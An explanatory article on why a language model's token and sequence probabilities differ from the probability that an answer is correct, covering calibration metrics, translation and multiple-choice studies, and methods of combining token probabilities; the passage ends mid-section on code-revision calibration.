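# Why a language model's token probabilities can mislead as confidence scores

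## What does a decoder's probability refer to?

A generative language model writes text one piece, or token, at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, adds one to the text, and repeats. Generating an answer therefore already produces these probabilities, and developers often use them as confidence scores, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that give the chance that an output is correct. A good confidence score lets a person or a program accept some answers and check the rest.

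Google's developer blog recommends using token probabilities as confidence scores. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, calls their logarithms "a direct measure of the model's confidence" and shows how to accept a classification only when its probability passes a threshold such as 90 percent. But OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a similar guide, warns that the number reflects certainty in a classification and not whether the classification is right. The warning is sound because the probability describes a piece of text, which can be very likely and still false.

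### How a model writes an answer

The answer to "What is the capital of Illinois?" is Springfield, but Chicago comes to mind more easily. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) used this pair in an experiment on recalling capitals, with Chicago as the "intuitive" answer. The probabilities below are illustrative.

The model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. "Springfield" might consist of two, "Spring" and "field". At each position the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, which holds tens of thousands of them. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

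$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose only three tokens have a real chance of starting the answer: "The" with a score of 1.61, "Chicago" with 1.10 and "Spring" with 0.69. The exponentials of these scores are about 5, 3 and 2, so the tokens' probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each is a token probability, the probability the model assigns to a token at its position, given the input and all tokens before it.

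The probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities. With $x$ for the question and $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the output $y$, in order,

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}).$$

An answer's sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. This is called the autoregressive factorisation. The product includes the probability of the token that marks the end of the answer. If the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.3 and then stops with probability 0.9, the one-word answer has a sequence probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. For "Springfield", the product might be 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.18. For the full sentence "The capital is Springfield", it might be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about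 0.17.

The decoder needs a rule for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position. Here it starts with "The" and produces "The capital is Springfield", which is correct. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs at each step. With a limit of two, it first keeps "The" and "Chicago", then "The capital" (0.40) and the finished answer "Chicago" (0.27). After one more token, every continuation of "The capital" has a probability of 0.24 or less. Adding tokens can't raise that probability, so beam search returns "Chicago". This is a worse answer than the greedy one, but it has a higher probability, partly because it is shorter.

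Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, give a two-token example with the same outcome. Greedy decoding produces the correct "That's awesome", with probability 0.36, while beam search with a width of two returns the wrong "It's ok", with probability 0.364. The wrong choice results from a small error in one token probability. The model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6, where an ideal model would give 0.7.

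The remaining method is sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. It would return the bare answer "Chicago" about 27 times in 100. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) states that conversational systems have abandoned beam search for sampling, usually with a setting called temperature. A temperature $T$ raises each token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of "The" as the opening token rises from 0.50 to 0.66, and that of "Chicago" falls from 0.30 to 0.24. So the chance that the system writes "Chicago" depends on the temperature, which is unrelated to whether "Chicago" is correct.

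### Likely text and correct answers

By now there are two probabilities on the table, one for a token and one for a string. The person asking about Illinois wants another: the probability that the answer is correct. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, write it, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$c(x, \hat{y}) = P(\hat{y} \text{ is correct} \mid x, \hat{y}),$$

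where $\hat{y}$ is the answer the model gave. Compare this with the sequence probability, $P(\hat{y} \mid x)$. There the uncertain event is that the model writes $\hat{y}$. In the confidence score $\hat{y}$ is already on the page, and the uncertain event is that it is right.

| Quantity | What is uncertain | In the Illinois example |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Which token comes next | "Chicago" opens the answer: 0.30 |
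| Sequence probability | Which string the model writes | The whole answer is "Chicago": 0.27 |
| Probability of being correct | Whether the answer is true | "Chicago" is the capital: 0 |

Sequence probability can also understate the chance that an answer is correct. "Springfield" is certainly correct but has a sequence probability of only 0.18, because some of the probability for the right answer has gone to other wordings, such as the full sentence. In a real example from OpenAI's guide, a model had to output the blue heart emoji and its name. It did so correctly in 14 tokens, with a joint probability of about 72 percent. The least probable token was the punctuation before the emoji, at 89 percent, and the opening word "Here" had a probability of 95 percent. A reply with a different opening would have been just as correct. Reading the 72 percent as a confidence score would imply a 28 percent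 risk of error, though the uncertainty was largely about phrasing.

Better training on text alone would not close the gap. A model learns by adjusting its parameters to make the training text as probable as possible, and the ideal result is a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Aboulalaâ argues that this training pushes the model toward accurate probabilities for the event "this token comes next", but accuracy about that event does not imply accuracy about "this assertion is true". If 30 percent of the passages that answer the Illinois question begin with "Chicago", then a perfect model of those passages gives "Chicago" 0.30, which is exactly how often they begin that way.

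*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that choose among fixed options, extends this point to later training. Neither next-token prediction nor tuning on human preferences requires an answer's probability to match how often that answer is right. The string probabilities of the options need not sum to one, because some probability goes to other text. In the example above, the probabilities of "Springfield" and "Chicago" sum to 0.45.

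*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. It introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood on the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A version about 500 times smaller gave a true but unhelpful reply about mirrors reflecting light. The best model was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a human, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those models are long out of date, and the 58 percent never measured how truthful they were on ordinary questions, because the researchers had discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. The study is still useful for its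 account of how a closer fit to the training text can raise the probability of a falsehood.

A model can assign high probability to a wrong answer for reasons other than a misconception. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions for which the model had the right answer available, and found that between 9 and 43 percent came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

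Most training text is correct, so correct continuations should tend to be more probable than incorrect ones. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, find that this often holds across answers to different questions in the same dataset, but not reliably among several answers to the same question. The sequence probability therefore often carries some information about whether an answer is correct, but that does not make it the probability that the answer is correct.

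Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, go further and argue that in a question-answering system, the probability of an answer string should not match the probability that the answer is correct. In their example, a biased coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a model must predict the next toss. To be right as often as possible, the model should always write "heads". The string "heads" then has probability 1, but the prediction is correct only 60 percent of the time. A model that wrote "heads" 60 percent of the time would match the coin's frequencies but be right in only 52 percent of tosses. Similarly, a model asked for a person's date of birth should, to maximize accuracy, give its best guess every time, however uncertain that guess is. On this view, researchers who measure models and find them overconfident, as is common, are making a category error.

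They are right about what the number means, but it may still be useful as a confidence score. A thermometer with the wrong scale can be worth reading if someone has checked it against an accurate one. Similarly, one can check a model's probabilities by collecting its answers and measuring how well the probabilities predict which are correct.

### Calibration

Such a check needs many answers. A single answer is right or wrong, and neither outcome can show that 0.8 was the wrong number to attach to it. The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A confidence score is perfectly calibrated if

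$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be correct.

Since few answers share the same score, researchers group them into bins, such as 0.5 to 0.6. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

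The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the size of the bins into account. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins, and $|B_m|$ answers in bin $B_m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 80 of them are correct. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.60, and 55 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10, an average gap of ten percentage points.

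The absolute value keeps errors in different bins from cancelling. If 65 of the answers at 0.60 had been correct instead of 55, one bin would be overconfident and the other underconfident, but the ECE would still be 0.10. If those 200 answers were all in a single bin, the errors would cancel. Average confidence would be 0.775 and accuracy 0.725, so the ECE would fall to 0.05 with no change in the model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. ECE values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the binning is the same.

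### Ranking

Often the user of a confidence score only needs to know which answers to check first. For that, correct answers only have to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one wrong answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score. The AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

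In the example with 200 answers, 135 are correct and 65 are wrong. Among all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer has the higher score in 41 percent and the two tie in another 46 percent, so the AUROC is about 0.64. If every correct answer instead had a score of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.85, the ranking would be perfect and the AUROC would be 1, but the ECE would rise to 0.28 because the wrong answers' scores would be far too high. If all 200 answers had a score of 0.675, which is the overall accuracy, the ECE would drop to zero, but the score would be useless for finding the mistakes.

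| Scores for the same 200 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 0.60, as in the first example | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.216 |
| 0.99 if correct, 0.85 if wrong | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.235 |
| 0.675 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.219 |

The last column is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. The score depends on both calibration and ranking, but none of the measures in the table can replace the others. Here, the confidences that rank the answers perfectly have the worst Brier score, behind a constant confidence.

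The constant score is an extreme case, but Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, give it as a reason not to report ECE on its own. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a less obvious version can do well on both ECE and AUROC. It simulates 100,000 questions with ten answers each, and a score that depends only on how hard the question is. The score gets a perfect ECE, and an AUROC of 0.83 because answers to easy questions are more often correct. But it would give "Springfield" and "Chicago" the same number, since they are answers to the same question.

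## Are the probabilities of single tokens calibrated?

Measuring calibration on single tokens requires text with a known continuation. The token that actually comes next counts as correct, and every other token as wrong. In theory, there is good reason to expect calibrated token probabilities from a base model, a model trained only to predict the next token of text. In measurements, token probabilities are fairly well calibrated for base models that choose among lettered options, and less so for translation models that write whole sentences.

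### The log-loss argument

During training, the model assigns a probability to each token of a text. The penalty for each token, called the log loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. Training minimizes the average penalty.

Consider a position where only two tokens can follow. In the translation example above, an ideal model gives "That's" a probability of 0.7 and "It's" a probability of 0.3, because those are the rates at which they occur there. If a model gives "That's" the probability $p$, its expected log loss is

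$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p).$$

The slope of this function is $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = 0.7$.

| Probability given to "That's" | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.632 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

Accuracy would not have this effect, because any $p$ above 0.5 makes "That's" the top choice, which is right 70 percent of the time whether $p$ is 0.51 or 0.99. But the log loss penalises 0.99 heavily.

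The same holds for a vocabulary of any size. If $q$ is the true distribution of the next token and $p$ the model's, then

$$-\sum_v q(v) \ln p(v) = -\sum_v q(v) \ln q(v) + \sum_v q(v) \ln \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $q$. So the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

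This result is about expected loss, and several things can go wrong in practice. Training uses a finite sample, and a large model can lower its loss on that sample by memorising it, which pushes probabilities toward one. The model must also be able to represent the true distribution, and the optimiser must get close to it. Finally, the text used to check the probabilities must resemble the training text. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of this last condition failing. In two standard translation datasets, between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of the training "translations" were mostly copies of the source sentence. The paper's English–French model gave the first word of such a copy a probability that matched the rate of copies in training, as expected from the argument above. But the test sets contain no copies, so the same probability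 is too high there.

A model can be calibrated without being perfect, though, so a weaker version of the argument may be enough. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work that links calibration to corrections a model could easily learn. Suppose that whenever a model gives its top token a probability of 0.7, that token is right only 60 percent of the time. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 each time would reduce the loss, from 0.696 to 0.673 if there are only two possible tokens. Training should already have made such a simple improvement. This assumes that training leaves no easy gains behind, which is a modest assumption because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible. Nakkiran and colleagues use this assumption mainly to explain calibration over meanings, which a later section covers.

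### Translation models on true prefixes

Kumar and Sarawagi checked six publicly available translation models. At each position they gave the model the source sentence and the true beginning of a reference translation, then compared its probabilities with the token that came next in the reference. Models are trained under these same conditions, so the log-loss argument should apply, but they found to their surprise that five of the six models were overconfident. The ECE ranged from 2.9 to 9.8 percent, though these figures aren't directly comparable with other ECEs because they used a weighted version that covers the whole distribution and not only the top token. In the highest confidence group of the worst model, an English–Vietnamese one, the average confidence was 0.98 and the accuracy was 0.82.

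The token that ends the sentence was the least reliable. When one English–German model gave it a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the reference translation ended there only 60 percent of the time. An error in its probability matters more than most because this token determines the length of the translation.

Kumar and Sarawagi suggest that the models make poor use of information about how much of the source sentence they have already translated. They also point to attention, the mechanism that weights the source words at each step so that the model can average its representations of them. If the weights are spread over many words, it is unclear which word the model is translating, but the average hides this and the output probabilities may not reflect it. In the English–Vietnamese model, the ECE was 13.0 percent where attention was spread out and 9.0 percent where it was concentrated. In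 one German–English model, this pattern was reversed across all predictions taken together and appeared only among those with a probability of 0.8 or more.

The sixth model, a transformer, was slightly underconfident. Its developers had trained it with label smoothing, which lowers the correct token's target probability in the log loss from 1 to 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among all other tokens. The log-loss argument still applies, but to the altered target, so a token that is always right should get 0.9, and one that is right 80 percent of the time should get about 0.72. Label smoothing thus counters overconfidence by adding a bias toward underconfidence, and the model is calibrated only if the two cancel.

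Not every translation model of the period was miscalibrated. Ott and colleagues found theirs well calibrated at the token level, and Kumar and Sarawagi found the same in an initial check of an English–French model from the same software. Kumar and Sarawagi did not explain why this model differed from the miscalibrated ones. It was trained on 35.5 million sentence pairs, which may have helped, but it also had a different architecture. All these systems are small and old by current standards, but the miscalibrated ones show that minimising log loss on real data does not guarantee calibration, even on true prefixes.

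### When the model continues its own text

In training, a language model predicts each token from the real text before it, a procedure known as teacher forcing. In use, it predicts each token from what it has written so far, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The log-loss argument covers only prefixes like those in training, so a model could be perfectly calibrated on them and badly calibrated on its own output.

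The copied sentences show how this can happen. Ott and colleagues found that their model gave the first copied word a very low probability, but after about three copied words it continued the copy with near certainty. Those later probabilities are sensible predictions of the text, since a sentence that starts as a copy usually continues as one, but they don't show whether the translation is good. Only the first few tokens have probabilities low enough to signal a problem.

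Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, measured the effect on transformer models for three language pairs. For English–German, the ECE was 1.39 percent on true prefixes and 15.83 percent on the model's own output. With everything else kept the same, label smoothing reduced the ECE on generated text from 20.75 to 14.26 percent. The share of overestimated tokens fell from 52 to 40 percent, while the share of underestimated tokens rose from 10 to 14 percent. A graduated version, which smooths most where the model is most confident, reduced the ECE to 5.07 percent and made overestimated and underestimated tokens about equally common. Enlarging the whole model improved the translations but made calibration slightly worse.

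Some of the jump from 1.39 to 15.83 probably comes from how Wang and colleagues had to mark the tokens. Without a true prefix, there is no matching next token in the reference to compare with, so they aligned the finished output with the reference and counted the edits needed to turn one into the other. Suppose the reference answer to the Illinois question is "Springfield" and the model writes "The capital is Springfield". The first three words would count as errors because the reference doesn't contain them. But the model's 0.8 for "capital" after "The" may be an accurate probability for the next word, given how the sentence began. The measured error therefore includes both real overconfidence and valid differences in wording, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

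Other studies support the existence of exposure bias but don't settle how large it is. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that translations were less accurate when the model received its own earlier tokens than when it received the true ones. Even with true tokens, the second half of the English–German translations scored lower than the first, 8.36 against 9.43, so accumulated mistakes can't fully explain why later words are worse. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) questions whether errors accumulate at all. In its experiments, a language model continued from prefixes 100 tokens long. If errors accumulated, shuffling the prefixes should have badly distorted the text that followed, but the continuations were still fairly good. This finding concerns the quality of the text, and a model may recover its fluency after a mistake but still give the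 wrong probabilities.

### Base models on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties because the answer is a single letter, the model writes it first, and its probability is not split among paraphrases. Here a token's probability comes as close as it can to the probability that the answer is correct.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The prompt labelled the answer options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the researchers measured the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated across BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They were also well calibrated on LogiQA, a logic test that was difficult for them, which shows that a model needn't be accurate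 to be calibrated. They were well calibrated too on TruthfulQA, the collection of questions that invite misconceptions. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA when writing free answers, but they didn't when choosing among lettered options. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included five solved examples.

Calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model must see the options before it chooses, because otherwise different wordings would split the probability of the right answer, as they did with "Springfield". The earlier paper *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reports poor calibration over candidate answers for the models of its time, and an improvement when the researchers phrased each answer in several ways. Even with lettered options, accuracy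 and calibration both fell sharply when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Their largest model was biased against choosing that option, even when given twenty solved examples. The letter probabilities appear to be a more reliable guide to how the listed options compare with each other than to whether any of them is right.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the base version of GPT-4 as "highly calibrated" on part of MMLU, and less calibrated after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests the calibration of six open base models on MMLU.

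| Base model | Accuracy (percent) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.8 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4 | 0.040 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5 | 0.062 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0 | 0.103 |

These errors are small, though the larger Gemma model is worse than the smaller one, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size. The errors a user would experience are also slightly larger than these, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options of each question, not only the chosen one. For example, a model might give its chosen letter 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and choose correctly 90 percent of the time. The chosen letter is then overconfident by 0.07. Each of the other letters is right 3.3 percent of the time on average, so its gap is 0.023.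 The average gap over all four letters is 0.035, half the gap for the chosen letter, which is the one that matters to someone who reads only the answer.

In contrast, *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) reports that the calibration of the base model LLaMA worsened as the prompt included more solved examples. On a news classification task, a single example raised accuracy from 38 to 84 percent and the ECE from 0.10 to 0.42. Some of the study's numbers are hard to interpret. On a sentiment task, the model was right 95.8 percent of the time with an ECE of 0.458. At that accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 0.042 of the ECE, so the rest would have to be underconfidence. Yet the study also describes the larger models' confidence scores on this task as concentrated above 0.8, which would allow little underconfidence. The result is a reason to test calibration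 for each task and prompt, but weak evidence that base models are generally miscalibrated.

### Marbles, coins and random numbers

Another kind of test uses prompts that determine the right probability. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) wrote sentences in which someone draws a marble from a bag of, for example, 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and measured the model's probability for each colour as the next word. Red should get about 50 percent, but OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it 99.7 percent. Other prompts described lightning striking a grove with two kinds of tree, or a number drawn at random from a short interval. Models often followed the order of the options instead of the numbers. GPT-4o mini tended to choose the first option, and Llama 3.1 8B the second. Lovering and colleagues also cite Van Koevering and Kleinberg,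 who found that models' simulated coin flips favoured heads and whichever outcome the prompt mentioned first.

These results don't contradict the ones on multiple choice. The main calibration results concern models after post-training. The base models put only 30 to 54 percent of their probability on the two colours in the marble task, because many other words could follow, so their split between red and blue is hard to interpret. The log-loss argument predicts the rate at which "red" follows such sentences in the training text. That rate need not be 50.2 percent, because the people who wrote those sentences weren't drawing marbles.

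Wagner and Abend's argument about the biased coin might justify GPT-4o's answer, since red is slightly more likely. It doesn't justify the answers of a model that picks the first colour regardless of the numbers. Anyone who wants a token probability to match odds given in the prompt has reason to check first that it does.

### Why a calibrated model still makes false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that under certain assumptions a perfectly calibrated base model must make false statements. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, equally often in real text. They define calibration over whole pieces of information rather than tokens because a model can be calibrated at the token level and still produce mostly gibberish. Older models that predict each word from only the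 previous two naturally do this.

Their example is posts about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. No one can work out such a fact from other facts. Suppose the training data consists of a million such posts, all true, and 200,000 of them state a fact that no other post states. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method, then implies that about 20 percent of future posts will state a fact missing from the training data. About 20 percent of the posts a calibrated model generates must therefore also describe lunches missing from its training data. The model can't tell which of these lunches really happened, and vastly more of the possible ones didn't, so nearly all of that 20 percent will be false.

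In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds for at least 99 percent of training sets:

$$\text{false statements} \;\ge\; \text{facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The first term on each side is a rate, and $n$ is the number of training documents. With a million posts, a miscalibration of 0.05 and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the bound is 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 14 percent. The bound falls as miscalibration, the second term on the right, rises. A model that only repeated lunches from its training data would make no false statements, but it would give zero probability to things that happen 20 percent of the time. Its miscalibration would be 0.20, so the bound would allow an error rate of zero.

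The paper's title is stronger than its result. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that false statements are inevitable, because post-training can reduce them while making the model somewhat less calibrated. The theorem assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others, and it covers text generated without a prompt. It does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or invented references to publications, since most real publications appear many times in the training data. In a follow-up paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat false statements as errors in the simpler task of classifying statements as valid or not, and argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In a talk with the same title, Vempala (2025) proposed giving one point for a correct answer, zero for an expression of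 uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

Calibration limits how probable any one of these false statements can be. The model in the example spreads its 20 percent over an enormous number of invented lunches, so each is very unlikely, and a low probability for the whole statement would be a fair warning. But that uncertainty is spread across the tokens for the name, the dish, the restaurant and the day. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give a statement a probability of about one in a thousand, though none of the ten looks alarming by itself.

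## What goes wrong when token probabilities are combined into one score?

An answer of twenty tokens comes with twenty probabilities, so getting one confidence score means combining them. The obvious method is to multiply them. Each probability is conditional on all the tokens before it, so multiplying them doesn't treat the tokens as independent, like separate coin flips. In the Illinois example, "field" has a probability of 0.99 after "Spring", though it would be very unlikely as the first token of an answer. The product uses the 0.99, so it includes the link between the two tokens. By the chain rule of probability, the product is exactly the probability the model gives the whole answer. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, lists the absence of independence assumptions as a strength of neural systems over the statistical ones they replaced.

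Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact string, which depends on the string's length and wording as well as its content. The multiplication adds no error of its own, but it compounds any errors in the token probabilities.

### Small errors compound

Suppose a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.97 when the true probability is 0.95. A gap of 0.02 would pass as good calibration on single tokens. But multiplying the probabilities over the whole output gives $0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$ for the model and a true value of $0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$, so the model's sequence probability is almost three times too high. With 200 tokens, it would be about 65 times too high.

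The logarithm of the product of token probabilities is the sum of their logarithms, so errors in the log probabilities add up. If the errors are random and unrelated, many cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of the sequence length. If they all point the same way, the total grows in proportion to the length. Most of the translation models that Kumar and Sarawagi measured were overconfident, which is the second, worse case.

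Even when token probabilities are calibrated on average, their product can misstate the chance that a whole output is right. In a hypothetical collection of 50-token outputs, half are routine, with each token right 99 percent of the time, and half are difficult, with each token right 95 percent of the time. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.97 is perfectly calibrated over the whole collection, and its product is always 0.22. But 61 percent of the routine outputs and 8 percent of the difficult ones are right throughout, or about 34 percent overall. The product is therefore too low on average, and it doesn't distinguish routine outputs from difficult ones. A token-level test that pools tokens from both kinds would not detect the problem.

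### Longer outputs get lower scores

Multiplying token probabilities together gives a product that shrinks with each token, because each probability is below one. At 0.97 per token, the product is 0.74 for 10 tokens, 0.22 for 50, and 0.002 for 200. A good page of text always has a tiny probability because it shares the total with many other good pages. The product therefore needs some correction before it can serve as a confidence score for long text. A fixed threshold such as 0.9 would reject nearly everything longer than a phrase.

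The usual correction is the length-normalised probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an output of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_T$, it is

$$\left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T\right)^{1/T}.$$

The geometric mean gives 0.97 for all three outputs above. It removes the automatic penalty for length, but the score is then a typical probability per token. Unlike the product, which is the probability that the model writes the string, it isn't the probability of any event.

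### Four summaries of one answer

Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, one of which is the year the question asked for. The model gives that token a probability of 0.30 and each of the others 0.99. The last column of the table shows what happens if the model adds a polite closing sentence of 20 more tokens, also at 0.99 each.

| Summary | Original answer | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.25 | 0.20 |
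| Geometric mean | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The product here, 0.25, is close to the doubtful token's probability of 0.30 only because the answer is short. An answer of 139 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has about the same product, though none of its tokens is doubtful. So you can't tell from a product of 0.25 whether the model gave one crucial fact a low probability or just produced a long answer.

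Both means barely reflect the year's low probability, and padding the answer raises them further. The arithmetic mean is less sensitive to that probability. If the year had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.30, the geometric mean would fall to 0.70, but the arithmetic mean would still be 0.94.

The minimum token probability reflects the doubtful year but ignores every other token. It would still be 0.30 if all twenty tokens were that doubtful, or if the year were certain and the doubtful token were an opening word with several good alternatives. In OpenAI's emoji example, the least probable token was a punctuation mark. The minimum also tends to be lower for longer answers, because they have more chances to contain an improbable token.

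In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) compared the minimum token probability with the mean on models that turn requests to a digital assistant into short programs. This is a good test because one wrong token usually ruins a program, while much of the rest is fixed syntax that any trained model predicts easily. Using the minimum instead of the mean lowered the ECE from 16.9 to 6.2 percent for BART-large and from 18.0 to 8.3 percent for T5-large. A third parser, which builds programs as graphs, had an ECE of about 5.5 percent either way, so the benefit of the minimum depends on the model even within a single task.

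### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

Ideally, a score would give the year a lot of weight and the polite closing almost none. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, try to get such weights from the model itself. In their example, an answer about what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969 repeats the date and mentions Buzz Aldrin, though neither detail has much to do with whether the answer is correct.

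In their method, the model first answers the question. It then receives a prompt that contains the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is right. The method ignores the verdict and looks at the attention weights on the tokens of the answer. If $a_i$ is the attention from the end of this prompt to token $i$ of the answer, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i \ln p_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{a_i}{a_1 + \cdots + a_T}.$$

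With equal weights, the score is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the year in the example above received half the total weight, the score would correspond to a probability of 0.54 instead of 0.93.

A model has many attention heads (1,024 in Mistral 7B), components that each compute their own weights, and most of them have little to do with whether an answer is correct. Lin, Trivedi and Sun scored each head by how well its weights separated right from wrong answers on 1,000 labelled questions, then averaged the weights of the best ten. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions the model had to answer from memory, Mistral 7B's AUROC was 0.692 with the product, 0.711 with the geometric mean and 0.767 with the attention weights. TokenSAR, an earlier method that deletes one token at a time and uses a second model to measure how much the meaning changes,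 reached 0.726. On the other two datasets, the attention weights improved on the better of the product and the geometric mean by only one to two points.

Some of the improvement comes from choosing heads on the same kind of question used in the test. When Lin, Trivedi and Sun chose heads on CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a given text, and used them on Natural Questions, the AUROC for Mistral fell to 0.727. That is still above the geometric mean, but by less than the variation between random splits of the data.

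The important tokens are easier to find in code revision, because most of a revised program is copied from the original and only a few edits decide whether it works. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, tested 14 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the geometric and arithmetic means of the token probabilities with the minimum and with a "lowest-K" score, the average probability of the K least probable tokens. For each output, they sorted the token probabilities from low to high and set K at the point where the values level off.

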